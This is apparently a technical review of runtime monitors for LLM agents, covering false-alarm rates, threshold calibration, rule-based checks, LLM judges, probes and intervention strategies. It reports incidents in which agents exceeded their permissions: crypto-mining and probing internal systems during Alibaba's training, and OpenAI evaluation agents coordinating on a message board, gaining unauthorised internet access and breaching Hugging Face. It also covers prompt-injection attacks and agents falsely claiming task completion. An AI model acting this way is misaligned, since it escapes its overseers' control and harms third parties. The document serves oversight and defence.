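Rules about the order of tool calls may be more useful than uncertainty, but their success depends heavily on the model. In *Why Formal Monitors Fail*, Zhang (2026) derived eight such rules from attacks on GPT-4o mini in AgentDojo's banking and office tasks. A rule might raise an alarm if the agent makes a payment within a few steps of reading an untrusted file. The monitor caught 75% of attacks with DeepSeek's chat model and 50% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang switched off two rules because each raised false alarms on more than 5% of harmless tasks.

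Zhang attributes the differences between models to "attack distribution entropy", which measures how many different patterns of tool calls the attacks produce. It does not measure the model's uncertainty. This entropy has a strong negative correlation with the monitor's detection rate (−0.87), but the sample is only eight models. Zhang also calculated it from the attacks that the monitor had missed, so it is weak evidence about attacks in general.

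### What raised the alarm in real incidents

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes an incident that occurred while a team at Alibaba was training ROME, a coding agent. The first signal came from the company's cloud firewall, which detected a burst of security violations from the training servers. The traffic included patterns typical of cryptocurrency mining and attempts to reach internal systems.

The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. When the violations recurred, it compared the firewall's timestamps with its records of the agent's work and found that the violations coincided with episodes in which the agent had called tools and run code. Nothing in the tasks or prompts called for the behaviour that caused the violations. The team needed the agent's records to find the cause, although those records hadn't raised the alarm. Token counts probably wouldn't have raised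 it either, because a mining program keeps running without any further output from the model.

The Hugging Face breach, which took place between July 11 and 13, 2026, followed weeks of warning signs. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent use an improvised message board and gain internet access that it wasn't supposed to have. The table lists the main alarms after that. Its Hugging Face entry comes from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and the others come from OpenAI's report.

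| Date | What raised the alarm | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A security tool at OpenAI detected a port sweep, a scan for reachable services | Staff traced it to an evaluation but advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary |
| July 5 | An internal software service had failed after sustained heavy use by agents | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7 |
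| By July 16 | A language model sorted Hugging Face's security alerts, and the combination of signals pointed to a break-in | Hugging Face removed the intruder and disclosed the breach |
| July 19 | A security tool at OpenAI detected unusual identity-related API calls | OpenAI stopped the evaluations and found evidence of a link to the breach on July 20 |

None of these alarms came from token counts or model uncertainty. The service failure came closest, but it was a sign of excessive requests to that service rather than token use, and OpenAI learned of the problem only after the service had gone down. Hugging Face could not see the agents' token counts because the agents ran on someone else's systems, so the victim of such an attack can rely only on network and security logs.

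Neither OpenAI nor Alibaba describes a test of token signals, so the incidents don't prove that these signals would have failed. OpenAI later found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to reason. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the evaluation's 898 tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. A high count of reasoning tokens might have identified some of the riskier runs, but OpenAI had deliberately given agents large token budgets, and long reasoning is normal on hard problems. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for flagging runs this way. A list of the unsolved tasks might have been a better guide to which runs to check.

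The alarms in June and early July came before the breach, so earlier detection alone wouldn't have prevented it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The company accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

OpenAI has since added checks for data theft and unusual traffic volumes on approved network connections. It has also expanded its monitoring of agents' written reasoning and actions. The company estimates that the expanded monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made this estimate after it knew what to look for.

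## How many false alarms do these monitors raise, and do their thresholds carry over?

When bad runs are rare, most alarms are false, even if the monitor does well in tests. Suppose an operator has 10,000 runs a day, 10 of them bad, and a monitor that detects 50% of bad runs and raises false alarms on 5% of good ones. Each day the monitor raises 5 true alarms and about 500 false ones, so its precision is 1%. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them all takes about 42 hours a day, which would occupy more than five full-time reviewers.

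For a base rate π, a detection rate D and a false-alarm rate F, the formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

In this example, even a monitor that caught all 10 bad runs would have a precision of only 2%. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, with detection still at 50%, would leave about 10 false alarms a day. Precision would rise to one third, and the reviews would take 75 minutes. The table gives the precision for a detection rate of 50%.

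| False-alarm rate | 10% of runs bad | 1% of runs bad | 0.1% of runs bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 53% | 9% | 1% |
| 1% | 85% | 34% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 83% | 33% |

Most tests use base rates at or beyond the left-hand side of this table. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) checked eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or otherwise abnormal agents. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

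They then tested their own detectors on records of finished runs. One is a simple classifier that uses the number of calls to each tool and ten measurements of behaviour, such as the number of steps and the length of tool results. Its AUROC was 0.879. If 2% of runs were hijacked, it would flag 203 of every 1,000 runs, and only about 15 of those would be hijacked. If 0.1% of runs were hijacked, only 0.4% of the runs it flagged would be hijacked.

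Precision also depends on the kind of harmless runs being monitored. The same classifier flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are easy to mistake for attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. An operator whose users often make unusual requests should therefore expect a higher false-alarm rate than one measured on routine tasks.

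Even a reported precision can be misleading without the base rate. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes a detector for runs in which an agent falsely claims to have completed a task. When it flags 10% of runs, half of the flagged runs are false alarms, which is only possible if at least 5% of all runs contain a false claim. If only 0.1% did, a detector that caught all of them while flagging 10% of runs would have a precision of 1%.

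### False alarms per step and per run

A monitor that checks every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step, the chance of at least one false alarm in a healthy run of 50 steps is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9%. Keeping the rate for the whole run at 0.1% would require a rate of about 0.002% per step.

The calculation assumes that false alarms at different steps are independent. They probably cluster in unusual runs, so fewer runs would be affected than calculated. Setting the threshold from the highest score in each healthy run, as Dubey and Huang and colleagues do, avoids this assumption. But a threshold set on 20-step runs could cause too many false alarms on 100-step runs.

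Operators rarely publish how many alarms their monitors raise. Some of the most detailed figures are for auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in which a language model reviews the agent's actions before they run. Auto mode doesn't use telemetry, but its false alarm rate is calculated the same way. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a quick first check wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. A second check, which reasons about the flagged actions, reduced this to 0.4% but increased the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, although Anthropic had only 52 real examples of such actions.

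If false alarms were independent, a rate of 0.4% per action would cause at least one in 18% of sessions with 50 reviewed actions, and the first check alone would cause at least one in 99%. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that a team at the software company Gusto found at least one blocked action in roughly 10% of its sessions. Some of those blocks were presumably justified, so the share of sessions with a false alarm was probably lower.

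### How a decent AUROC can go with a useless threshold

On AFTraj-2K, Dubey's monitor had an AUROC of 0.745 but detected only 4.8% of failures with a false-alarm budget of 5%. If the actual false-alarm rate matched the budget, flagging 5% of runs at random would have done slightly better, detecting about 5% of failures on average.

Both figures can be true because AUROC also counts thresholds that would flag half of all healthy runs. Suppose that five of 100 healthy runs are very long but legitimate jobs with the highest scores, and that every bad run scores higher than the other 95 healthy runs. The AUROC is 0.95, but a threshold that allows at most four false alarms won't catch any bad runs. In theory, a monitor could have an AUROC of 0.999 and still detect no bad runs at a false-alarm rate just below 0.1%.

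Most failures in AFTraj-2K ended soon after the onset, which was probably part of the problem. The monitor's running total could rise above that of a typical healthy run without having time to reach the alarm threshold.

A threshold can also fail because the scores are too coarse. Huang and colleagues tested monitors that sort unfinished runs into a limited number of risk states. When false alarms were limited to 10% of healthy runs, 25 of the 48 monitors raised no alarm on any test run, because too many healthy runs had reached the highest-risk state. If 15% of healthy runs reach that state, for example, the monitor has to flag all of them or none, so it must flag none to stay within the 10% limit. The best results came from a customer-service benchmark, where one setting detected 84% of failures with false alarms on 9% of healthy runs.

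### What happens when the agent or its users change

Dubey calibrated the monitor on agents using Qwen2.5 7B and then applied it to agents using Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks, tools and injected failures. The monitor flagged 75% of healthy runs, and its AUROC was 0.527, which is close to guessing. After recalibration on healthy Llama runs, the AUROC was 0.885, so the measurements were still useful for Llama, but the Qwen baseline was not.

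A matching baseline doesn't guarantee the intended false-alarm rate either. In a study of 55 runs at temperature 0.9, Dubey's monitor flagged 36% of healthy runs, even though its baseline came from healthy runs at the same temperature. In another test, at a lower temperature, the rate was 17%. Dubey attributes the 36% to the high temperature, but the small baseline probably contributed. The top 5% of a few dozen healthy runs is one or two runs, so a threshold set there depends heavily on chance.

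Three preprints on related monitors report similar problems. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests jailbreak detectors calibrated on prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tests a safety check for agents that relies on text similarity. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) tests LCF, a monitor that uses a model's inner layers.

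| Test | What changed after calibration | Intended false-alarm rate | Measured false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond AUROC*, one detector on four models | Real users' prompts instead of curated ones | 5% | 12% to 27% |
| *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, two models | New task templates and source formats | No alarms in 192 calibration cases | 8% and 36% |
| LCF, three kinds of attack | No deliberate change | 10% | 12.5% to 22% |

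In *Beyond AUROC*, the false-alarm rate stayed close to 5% on other Dolly prompts, so the increase came from the kind of prompt, and more prompts from the same collection wouldn't have prevented it. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, the stricter threshold also reduced the number of real problems detected with one model from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19, and the operator would still have received more false alarms than intended.

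The LCF paper attributes its excess false alarms to chance, given a calibration set of only 200 examples. But with 200 examples, chance typically moves a 10% rate by about two percentage points in either direction. Chance doesn't easily explain a rate of 22%, or why all the reported rates were above the target.

New tools can have an even larger effect. Abbasi and colleagues trained their detectors on four domains, such as email and banking, and tested them on a fifth with different tools. The classifier described above flagged 12% to 32% of harmless runs in domains it was trained on and 50% to 72% in new ones. A version that used only the ten behavioural measurements, without the tools' names, had a threshold that still worked in four of the five domains. This version was a weaker detector, with an AUROC of 0.830, but the result suggests that general measurements such as run length carry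 over better than tool names.

However, even the link between run length and failure can differ between tasks. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, a longer transcript indicated failure on airline tasks, with an AUROC of 0.740. On retail tasks, failing runs were slightly shorter than successful ones, and the AUROC was 0.456. A measure of how unusual the transcript's text was fell from an AUROC of 0.805 to 0.547 when the researchers replaced the model that played the customer but kept the same agent.

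### What shifts a baseline, and what recalibration costs

Many routine changes alter the measurements of healthy runs. The token figures below are based on the 20-step run from the first section, which has 290,000 input tokens.

| Change | Effect on healthy runs |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | Different wording, surprisal, token use and run length |
| Higher temperature | More varied text and actions |
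| New tools or result formats | Unfamiliar actions, and longer or shorter results |
| 2,000 more tokens of instructions | 40,000 more input tokens per run |
| Caching stops working | Uncached input rises from about 24,000 to 290,000 tokens, with no change in the total |
| Harder tasks | More steps and more tokens |

Recalibrating Dubey's monitor takes negligible computing time, but it requires new healthy runs with the same temperature, tools and latency as the agent in service. For a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the quantile rule described earlier needs at least 999 of them. If each resembled the 20-step run, generating them before launch would cost about $2,900 for input alone, at GPT-6 Astra's list price without a caching discount. If a person had to confirm that each run was healthy, at five minutes per run, the checking would take about 83 hours.

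Skipping that confirmation is risky. If 0.1% of runs are bad, a baseline of 999 unchecked runs contains about one bad run on average. For a baseline of that size, the rule sets the threshold just above the highest score, so a single bad run with a very high score could make the monitor miss similar bad runs.

Adjusting the threshold without labels only partly helps. Abbasi and colleagues used 200 unlabelled runs from the new domain to reset the threshold so that the detector would flag as many runs as before. The classifier's false-alarm rate fell to between 22% and 31%. But after the same adjustment, a second detector, a recurrent network, caught only 12% to 27% of attacks in a calculation that assumed a 2% attack rate.

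AWS recommends updating baselines continually, with weekly windows for agents that developers are still changing and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. It warns that a baseline fixed at launch will eventually flag every day as abnormal. However, an agent whose prompt or model changes every week never has the two to four weeks of data from a single version that a new baseline needs.

### Alert fatigue

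Reviewers may also stop paying attention when nearly every alarm is false. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

A controlled study with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. In each session, a research company replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know what the study was measuring, and only 13.6% refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

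If reviewers were equally inattentive in the opening example, they would act on about 0.7 of the 5 true alarms a day, and the operator would pay for 42 hours of reviewing each day to stop those runs. Dedicated reviewers would probably do better than testers who were busy coding in an unfamiliar environment. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with auto mode. Still, the decline over a session suggests that false alarms do more harm than taking up reviewers' time.

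### Choosing a threshold

The right threshold depends on the cost of a false alarm, c_f, the loss that a true alarm prevents, c_m, and the base rate. If p is the probability that a flagged run is bad, an alarm is worth raising when p × c_m exceeds (1 − p) × c_f, or

$$p > \frac{c_f}{c_f + c_m}$$

Most monitors' scores aren't probabilities, so in practice operators have to compare thresholds on recorded runs. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile if

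$$\frac{\Delta D}{\Delta F} > \frac{(1-\pi)\,c_f}{\pi\,c_m}$$

where ΔD and ΔF are the increases in the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

Suppose that a strict threshold detects 20% of bad runs with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and a loose one detects 50% with a rate of 5%. Reviewing a false alarm costs $5. With 10,000 runs a day, 10 of them bad, the daily cost of missed failures and false alarms is as follows:

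| Loss per missed failure | No monitor | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $100 | $130 | $2,550 |
| $600 | $6,000 | $4,850 | $5,500 |
| $5,000 | $50,000 | $40,050 | $27,500 |

If each failure costs $600, the loose threshold is better than no monitor but worse than the strict one. It catches three more bad runs a day than the strict threshold but raises 490 more false alarms, which works out to about $820 for each additional catch. An operator who compared the loose threshold only with having no monitor would miss that the strict one is better.

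The base rate is often the hardest number to estimate. If one run in 1,000 is bad, a random sample of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of containing no bad runs. A team that can't estimate the rate could instead choose the number of alarms based on how much time it has to review them. With two hours a day, it could review the 24 highest-scoring runs for five minutes each. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* also recommends using such monitors to rank runs for review.

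How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the alarm triggers. If the loose threshold stopped runs automatically, it would end about 500 healthy runs a day. Auto mode usually returns the blocked action to the agent with an explanation, so Anthropic says a false alarm leads to a single retry. Anthropic acknowledges that even a 0.4% false alarm rate would be a serious problem for long tasks if every false alarm ended the session.

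A missed failure can do far more harm than a false alarm. Stopping OpenAI's evaluation after the security alarm of June 27, 2026, would have delayed it. During the intrusions that followed in July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, Axios reports. It is easier to see in hindsight that the delay would have been worthwhile, and stopping that one evaluation might not have prevented the breach.

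The June alarm was correct, but it prevented nothing because staff let the evaluation continue. An operator should therefore multiply c_m by the chance that someone acts on a true alarm. If that chance falls as false alarms increase, a loose threshold is less useful than the table suggests.

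## How do these signals compare with other checks, and what should an alarm trigger?

Telemetry is rarely the most accurate way to check an agent. If the operator can write down the conditions a correct result must meet, rule-based checks catch at least as many failures with far fewer false alarms. LLM judges catch failures that can only be noticed by understanding the task, and probes of a model's internal activations predict failure earlier. Telemetry is still useful because it costs very little and works with closed models.

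| Check | Access needed | Cost | Catches well | Often misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry monitor | Records of each step, healthy runs | Under a millisecond per step | Loops, tool errors, sudden drift | Plausible false data, slow drift |
| Rule-based check | Tool results, rules for the task | Negligible | Wrong totals, skipped steps, malformed results | Anything without a rule |
| LLM judge | Text of the run | A model call per check | Drift to another goal | Corrupted context |
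| Activation probe | Model's inner layers, labelled runs | Small calculation per step | Runs on tasks that are too hard | Which attempt at a task will fail |

The response to an alarm matters as much as its accuracy, because interrupting an agent can turn a successful run into a failure.

### Rule-based checks

Dubey tested two checks on tasks in which agents had to report a total. One recalculates the total from the tool results the agent received. The other, a coverage check, confirms that the agent made every tool call the task requires. The table compares them with the telemetry monitor on the same runs.

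| | Failures caught, temperature 0.2 | False alarms | Failures caught, temperature 0.9 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculated total | 60% | 0 of 63 | 65% | 0 of 38 |
| Total and coverage | 96% | 0 of 63 | 96% | 0 of 38 |
| Telemetry monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) | 40% | 6 of 38 (16%) |

Dubey wrote the checks after inspecting failures from the runs at temperature 0.2, so those results are probably too good. On 120 later runs, with the checks unchanged, the recalculated total caught 54% of failures and both checks together caught 93%, with no false alarms on 64 healthy runs. With so few healthy runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 4.6% at 95% confidence, which would mean hundreds of false alarms a day for an operator with 10,000 daily runs.

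The evidence is stronger for a third check, which compares each tool result with the formats that the tool can return. It raised no alarms on 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of runs with corrupted context and 44% of loops, but none of the other injected failures. It also works during the run, whereas a wrong total can be detected only after the agent states it. Of the check's 218 alarms, 215 came within one step of the start of the failure.

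Very simple rules can also catch failures that telemetry misses. In seven runs, the agent stopped without giving an answer, and the monitors missed this. Checking whether the last step was empty or contained only a tool call caught all seven.

However, rules can't detect a tool result that is wrong but plausible. If a tool returns a price of $45 instead of $54, the recalculated total will match the agent's wrong answer. Many tasks, such as writing a market analysis, also have no total to recalculate and no fixed list of required calls.

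### LLM judges

Dubey tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge on 161 prompts from labelled runs. It detected 55% of failures and raised false alarms in 5% of healthy cases. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 44% to 65% for detection and 2% to 13% for false alarms. The monitor's 54% in the table above comes from different runs, so the similar figures don't show that the two are equally good.

The judge caught all 21 cases of drift to another goal but only 18% of the cases with corrupted context, all of which the monitor caught. The monitor may do worse on other agents, since it missed at least half of the runs with malformed tool data in Dubey's other tests. A stronger judge than Gemini 2.5 Flash might also miss fewer cases.

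Training a judge for the task can help more than using a larger model. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to read a run after every step and either let it continue or raise an alarm. The alarm has to identify the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have let the run succeed. Its training included pairs of unfinished runs that differed only in whether they contained that step.

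On test runs from the same collection, the model had an F1 score of 66, counting only alarms that named the exact step. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the general models, scored 47. The model raised false alarms on 2.4% of healthy runs, compared with 43% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A method based on perplexity had an F1 score of 14, lower than the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's 21.

These results probably overstate the trained model's performance, because its training and test failures were produced in the same way, many by inserting errors into good runs. Its lead was also smaller on research tasks that required tools, with an F1 of 49 compared with 42. On a separate collection of failures, it identified the right step in 58% of cases, compared with 38% for GPT-4.1. That collection has no healthy runs, so it can't be used to measure false alarms.

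Dubey's monitor detected only 4.8% of failures on AFTraj-2K, Zhang and colleagues' collection. The comparison isn't fair, because the auditor learned from labelled failures and the monitor didn't. Still, the size of the gap suggests that the text of a run contains a lot of information that telemetry misses. The auditor requires a pass through a 7-billion-parameter model at every step.

### Activation probes

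A probe is a simple classifier that predicts an outcome from a model's hidden states. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict failure from the hidden state at the end of each action. The agents used three open-weight models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and were tested in a crafting game and a simulated shop.

With Qwen2.5 7B in the crafting game, the probe had an AUROC of 0.86 after one step. With Qwen3 1.7B in the shop, its AUROC rose from 0.59 after the first step to 0.90 after the third.

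Ruan and colleagues also trained a classifier on log-probabilities, token counts, conversation length and earlier error messages, all of which take little compute to collect. They set both methods to let about 95% of successful runs finish and compared how many generated tokens each saved by stopping the other runs.

| Agent and task | Tokens saved with the probe | Tokens saved with telemetry |
|---|---|---|
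| Qwen3 1.7B, shop | 41.6% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, crafting game | 42.2% | 24.8% |

Adding telemetry to the probe brought no further savings, so an operator who already has access to the hidden states would gain little from these token signals.

Losing 5% of successful runs may be too high a price. Proving a lower loss takes more data, because even a monitor that never stops a run needs enough successful test runs to show that it is safe. To certify with 95% confidence that a share ρ of successful runs survives, the number of successful runs must be at least

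$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln \rho}$$

This comes to 59 runs for a target of 95% and 299 for 99%.

A high AUROC may also show only that a monitor can recognise hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent runs two coding tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores each run with its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, although it has no information about individual runs. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.50.

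In general, the AUROC over all runs is a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{all}} = w\,A_{\text{same task}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{other pairs}}$$

Here w is the share of pairs of one failed and one successful run in which both runs came from the same model on the same task. In their data, w was below 0.07%, so a monitor's ability to tell a model's good attempts at a task from its bad ones had almost no effect on the overall AUROC.

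Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used several monitors, including Dubey's, and probes of two larger open-weight models to compare repeated attempts by the same model at the same task. Early in the run, the AUROC was only about 0.50 to 0.55. It rose to 0.65 after 20 turns for agents using Llama 3 models but stayed near 0.50 for an agent using Qwen3-Coder.

The probes in *Doomed from the Start* could have the same weakness. Ruan and colleagues tested them on tasks that weren't in the training data, but a probe could still detect that a new task is hard. The probes would save tokens either way, since giving up on a hopeless task also saves tokens. But an operator who wants to solve as many tasks as possible on a fixed budget needs to know which attempts to abandon. In simulations based on recorded runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that early stopping helped only when the AUROC within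 a task reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Choosing which tasks to spend tokens on worked better.

FailFast–RestartSmart, another cited method, trains its monitor by comparing successful and failed runs of the same task. It reduced token use by 15% to 20% at a false-alarm rate of 5%, so early stopping may be more promising with monitors trained this way.

### Escalation from a monitor to a judge

Escalation uses a lightweight monitor to decide when to call a compute-intensive judge. Dubey tested it only on simulated telemetry, so the results are weak evidence about real agents.

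Dubey first assumed a judge that detects 90% of failures and raises false alarms in 2% of healthy cases. Under that assumption, escalation detected about 82% as many failures as calling the judge at every step, with 8% of the calls. When Dubey instead used the accuracy measured for Gemini 2.5 Flash, escalation detected only 43% as many, with 6% of the calls.

A likely reason for the drop is that a judge called at every step has several chances to notice a failure. If each call has a 55% chance of catching a failure and the calls are independent, three calls catch 91% of failures, compared with 55% for a single call. With a 90% chance per call, the extra calls help much less. Real judges probably repeat some of their mistakes, which would also make the extra calls less useful.

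The operator in the previous section has 10,000 runs a day, and the monitor flags 5 of the 10 bad runs and about 500 healthy ones. If a judge with the measured accuracy reads each flagged run once, and its errors are independent of the monitor's, it confirms about 3 true alarms and 26 false ones. People then spend less than two and a half hours a day reviewing alarms instead of 42, but 7 of the 10 bad runs go undetected. At GPT-6 Astra's list price, reading a 24,000-token conversation once and writing a 200-token verdict costs $0.25. The judge costs about $126 a day, compared with $31,000 for rereading every conversation at every step.

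A judge that reviews only flagged runs can't find failures that the monitor missed. It may also reject the monitor's best alarms. If the judge recognises only 18% of cases with corrupted context, it will dismiss 82% of the monitor's correct alarms about them. Operators could send alarms about tool results straight to a person and have the judge check for drift at fixed points in the run.

### Why interrupting an agent can backfire

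In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict failure from an unfinished run. The model's AUROC was 0.94 on held-out tasks. When it predicted failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or added a warning to the conversation. The table gives success rates on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, and ALFWorld, the simulated household.

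| Agent's model | HotPotQA, no intervention | HotPotQA, with intervention | ALFWorld, no intervention | ALFWorld, with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 57.0% | 49.7% to 54.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% to 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7% to 70.3% | 14.7% | 13.4% to 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7% to 38.5% | 16.1% | 15.3% to 16.6% |

Intervention never improved results on HotPotQA, and it cost MiniMax-M2.1 at least 25 percentage points. Vasudev and colleagues explain the results with a simple formula for the change in the success rate:

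$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

Here p is the share of runs that fail without intervention, r is the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d is the share of successful runs that it ruins. Intervention therefore helps only if

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

In a pilot with Qwen3 8B on 50 household tasks, intervention rescued about 12% of failing runs (r) and broke about 56% of runs that would otherwise have succeeded (d). At those rates, intervention helps only if more than 82% of runs would fail without it. The failure rate was 89%, and intervention did help. But the estimate of d is very rough because the pilot had so few successful runs.

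In the HotPotQA runs that intervention ruined, it came at the first or second step, when the agent was already about to succeed. Undoing a correct action made some agents abandon the right answer and start unnecessary searches. With Qwen3 8B, allowing interventions only after step 5 reduced the harm, but the success rate was still 53%, down from 57% without intervention.

Better prediction would help only a little. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail would raise success on HotPotQA by 4 to 8 percentage points. Running the agent twice and always choosing the better result would add 7 to 11 points. Both estimates assume perfect knowledge of which runs fail, and the second approach also needs the compute for two full runs.

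### Rolling back and naming the problem

Rolling back worked much better in Dubey's experiments. When a rule-based check found an error, the harness returned the agent to the last step where it had gathered information and let it continue from there. The table shows the share of 55 wrong runs that ended correctly, averaged over three repeats.

| What the agent received after the rollback | Runs repaired |
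|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16% |
| Which check failed, without any values | 45% |
| A general instruction to check its work | 36% |
| The specific finding, with values | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

An agent given no new information could still succeed because its next attempt could differ by chance, so the 16% is the right baseline for the other methods. Naming the failed check was the only method that beat it by a statistically significant margin after Dubey corrected for testing several methods. Giving the agent more information didn't improve the result, even though 26 of the 55 specific findings contained the correct total.

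Over all 120 runs, naming the failed check raised the success rate from 52% to 73%. The checks had flagged no correct runs, so intervening could not ruin any and d was zero. The alarms in *The Intervention Paradox* were predictions of failure, so they could also flag runs that would have succeeded.

Rolling back on a telemetry alarm would be riskier. Suppose a monitor flags 54% of failing runs and 17% of successful ones, as in the comparison above. If rolling back repairs 45% of the failing runs it interrupts and ruins half of the successful ones it interrupts, r is 24% and d is 8.5%. Rolling back then helps only if more than 26% of runs would otherwise fail. At a failure rate of 5%, it would lower the success rate by about 7 percentage points.

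A retry also can't fix a broken tool, which is why it didn't end the loops described earlier. In a live test with five kinds of injected failure, retrying fixed only goal drift, and did so in four of five runs.

### Restarting after the run

Li and colleagues compared restarting an agent with interrupting it on web research and expert questions. In the interruption method, the agent paused to reflect and make a new plan whenever its stated confidence fell below 80. In the restart method, the agent finished the run and, if its final confidence was below 90, started again with a note that its previous answer was probably wrong. An agent could make up to ten attempts.

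Restarting achieved higher accuracy with both models on all three benchmarks, for a similar number of steps. One likely reason is that stated confidence is a weak signal until near the end of a run. An interruption may also disrupt an agent that is already switching to a better line of search.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the methods also differed in their thresholds and in the information they gave the agent. Counting steps probably understates how many tokens restarting saves. In the first section's example, two runs of 20 steps use 580,000 input tokens, while a single run of 40 steps uses 980,000, because each new run starts with a short conversation.

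### Matching the response to the alarm

How much an operator should risk on an alarm depends on how reliable the alarm is and whether the agent's actions can be undone.

| Response | When it makes sense | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm | The signal is weak and any damage is easy to repair | Almost nothing |
| Ask a person | The next action could do serious harm | A reviewer's time and a delay |
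| Re-check with a rule or a judge | The alarm is uncertain and a better check exists | A calculation or a model call |
| Roll back | A reliable check has found the error and the later actions can be undone | Possibly a successful run |
| Restart | The run is finished and changed nothing outside | Another full run |
| Stop | The agent is looping, a tool is broken or spending is out of control | The unfinished work |

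Waiting until the end suits web research because searching and reading pages change nothing outside the agent. But an agent that has already paid an invoice may pay it again after a restart. Returning the conversation to an earlier step doesn't undo the payment. File changes are easier to reverse if the harness saves a copy of the files first.

Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent may have caused irreversible side effects before anyone can diagnose the finished run. For payments, emails and permanent deletions, the harness therefore has to intervene after the model has written the tool call but before the tool runs. Early uncertainty signals are too weak to use for choosing which of these calls to check, so it is safer to check every call of a type that can't be undone, whether or not the monitor has raised an alarm.

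Such checks can be worthwhile even if harmful actions are rare. Suppose a judge costs $0.25 per call, detects 55% of harmful actions and flags 5% of harmless ones, and each false alarm takes $5 of a reviewer's time. If a harmful action costs $5,000, checking every action pays off when more than about one in 5,500 is harmful.
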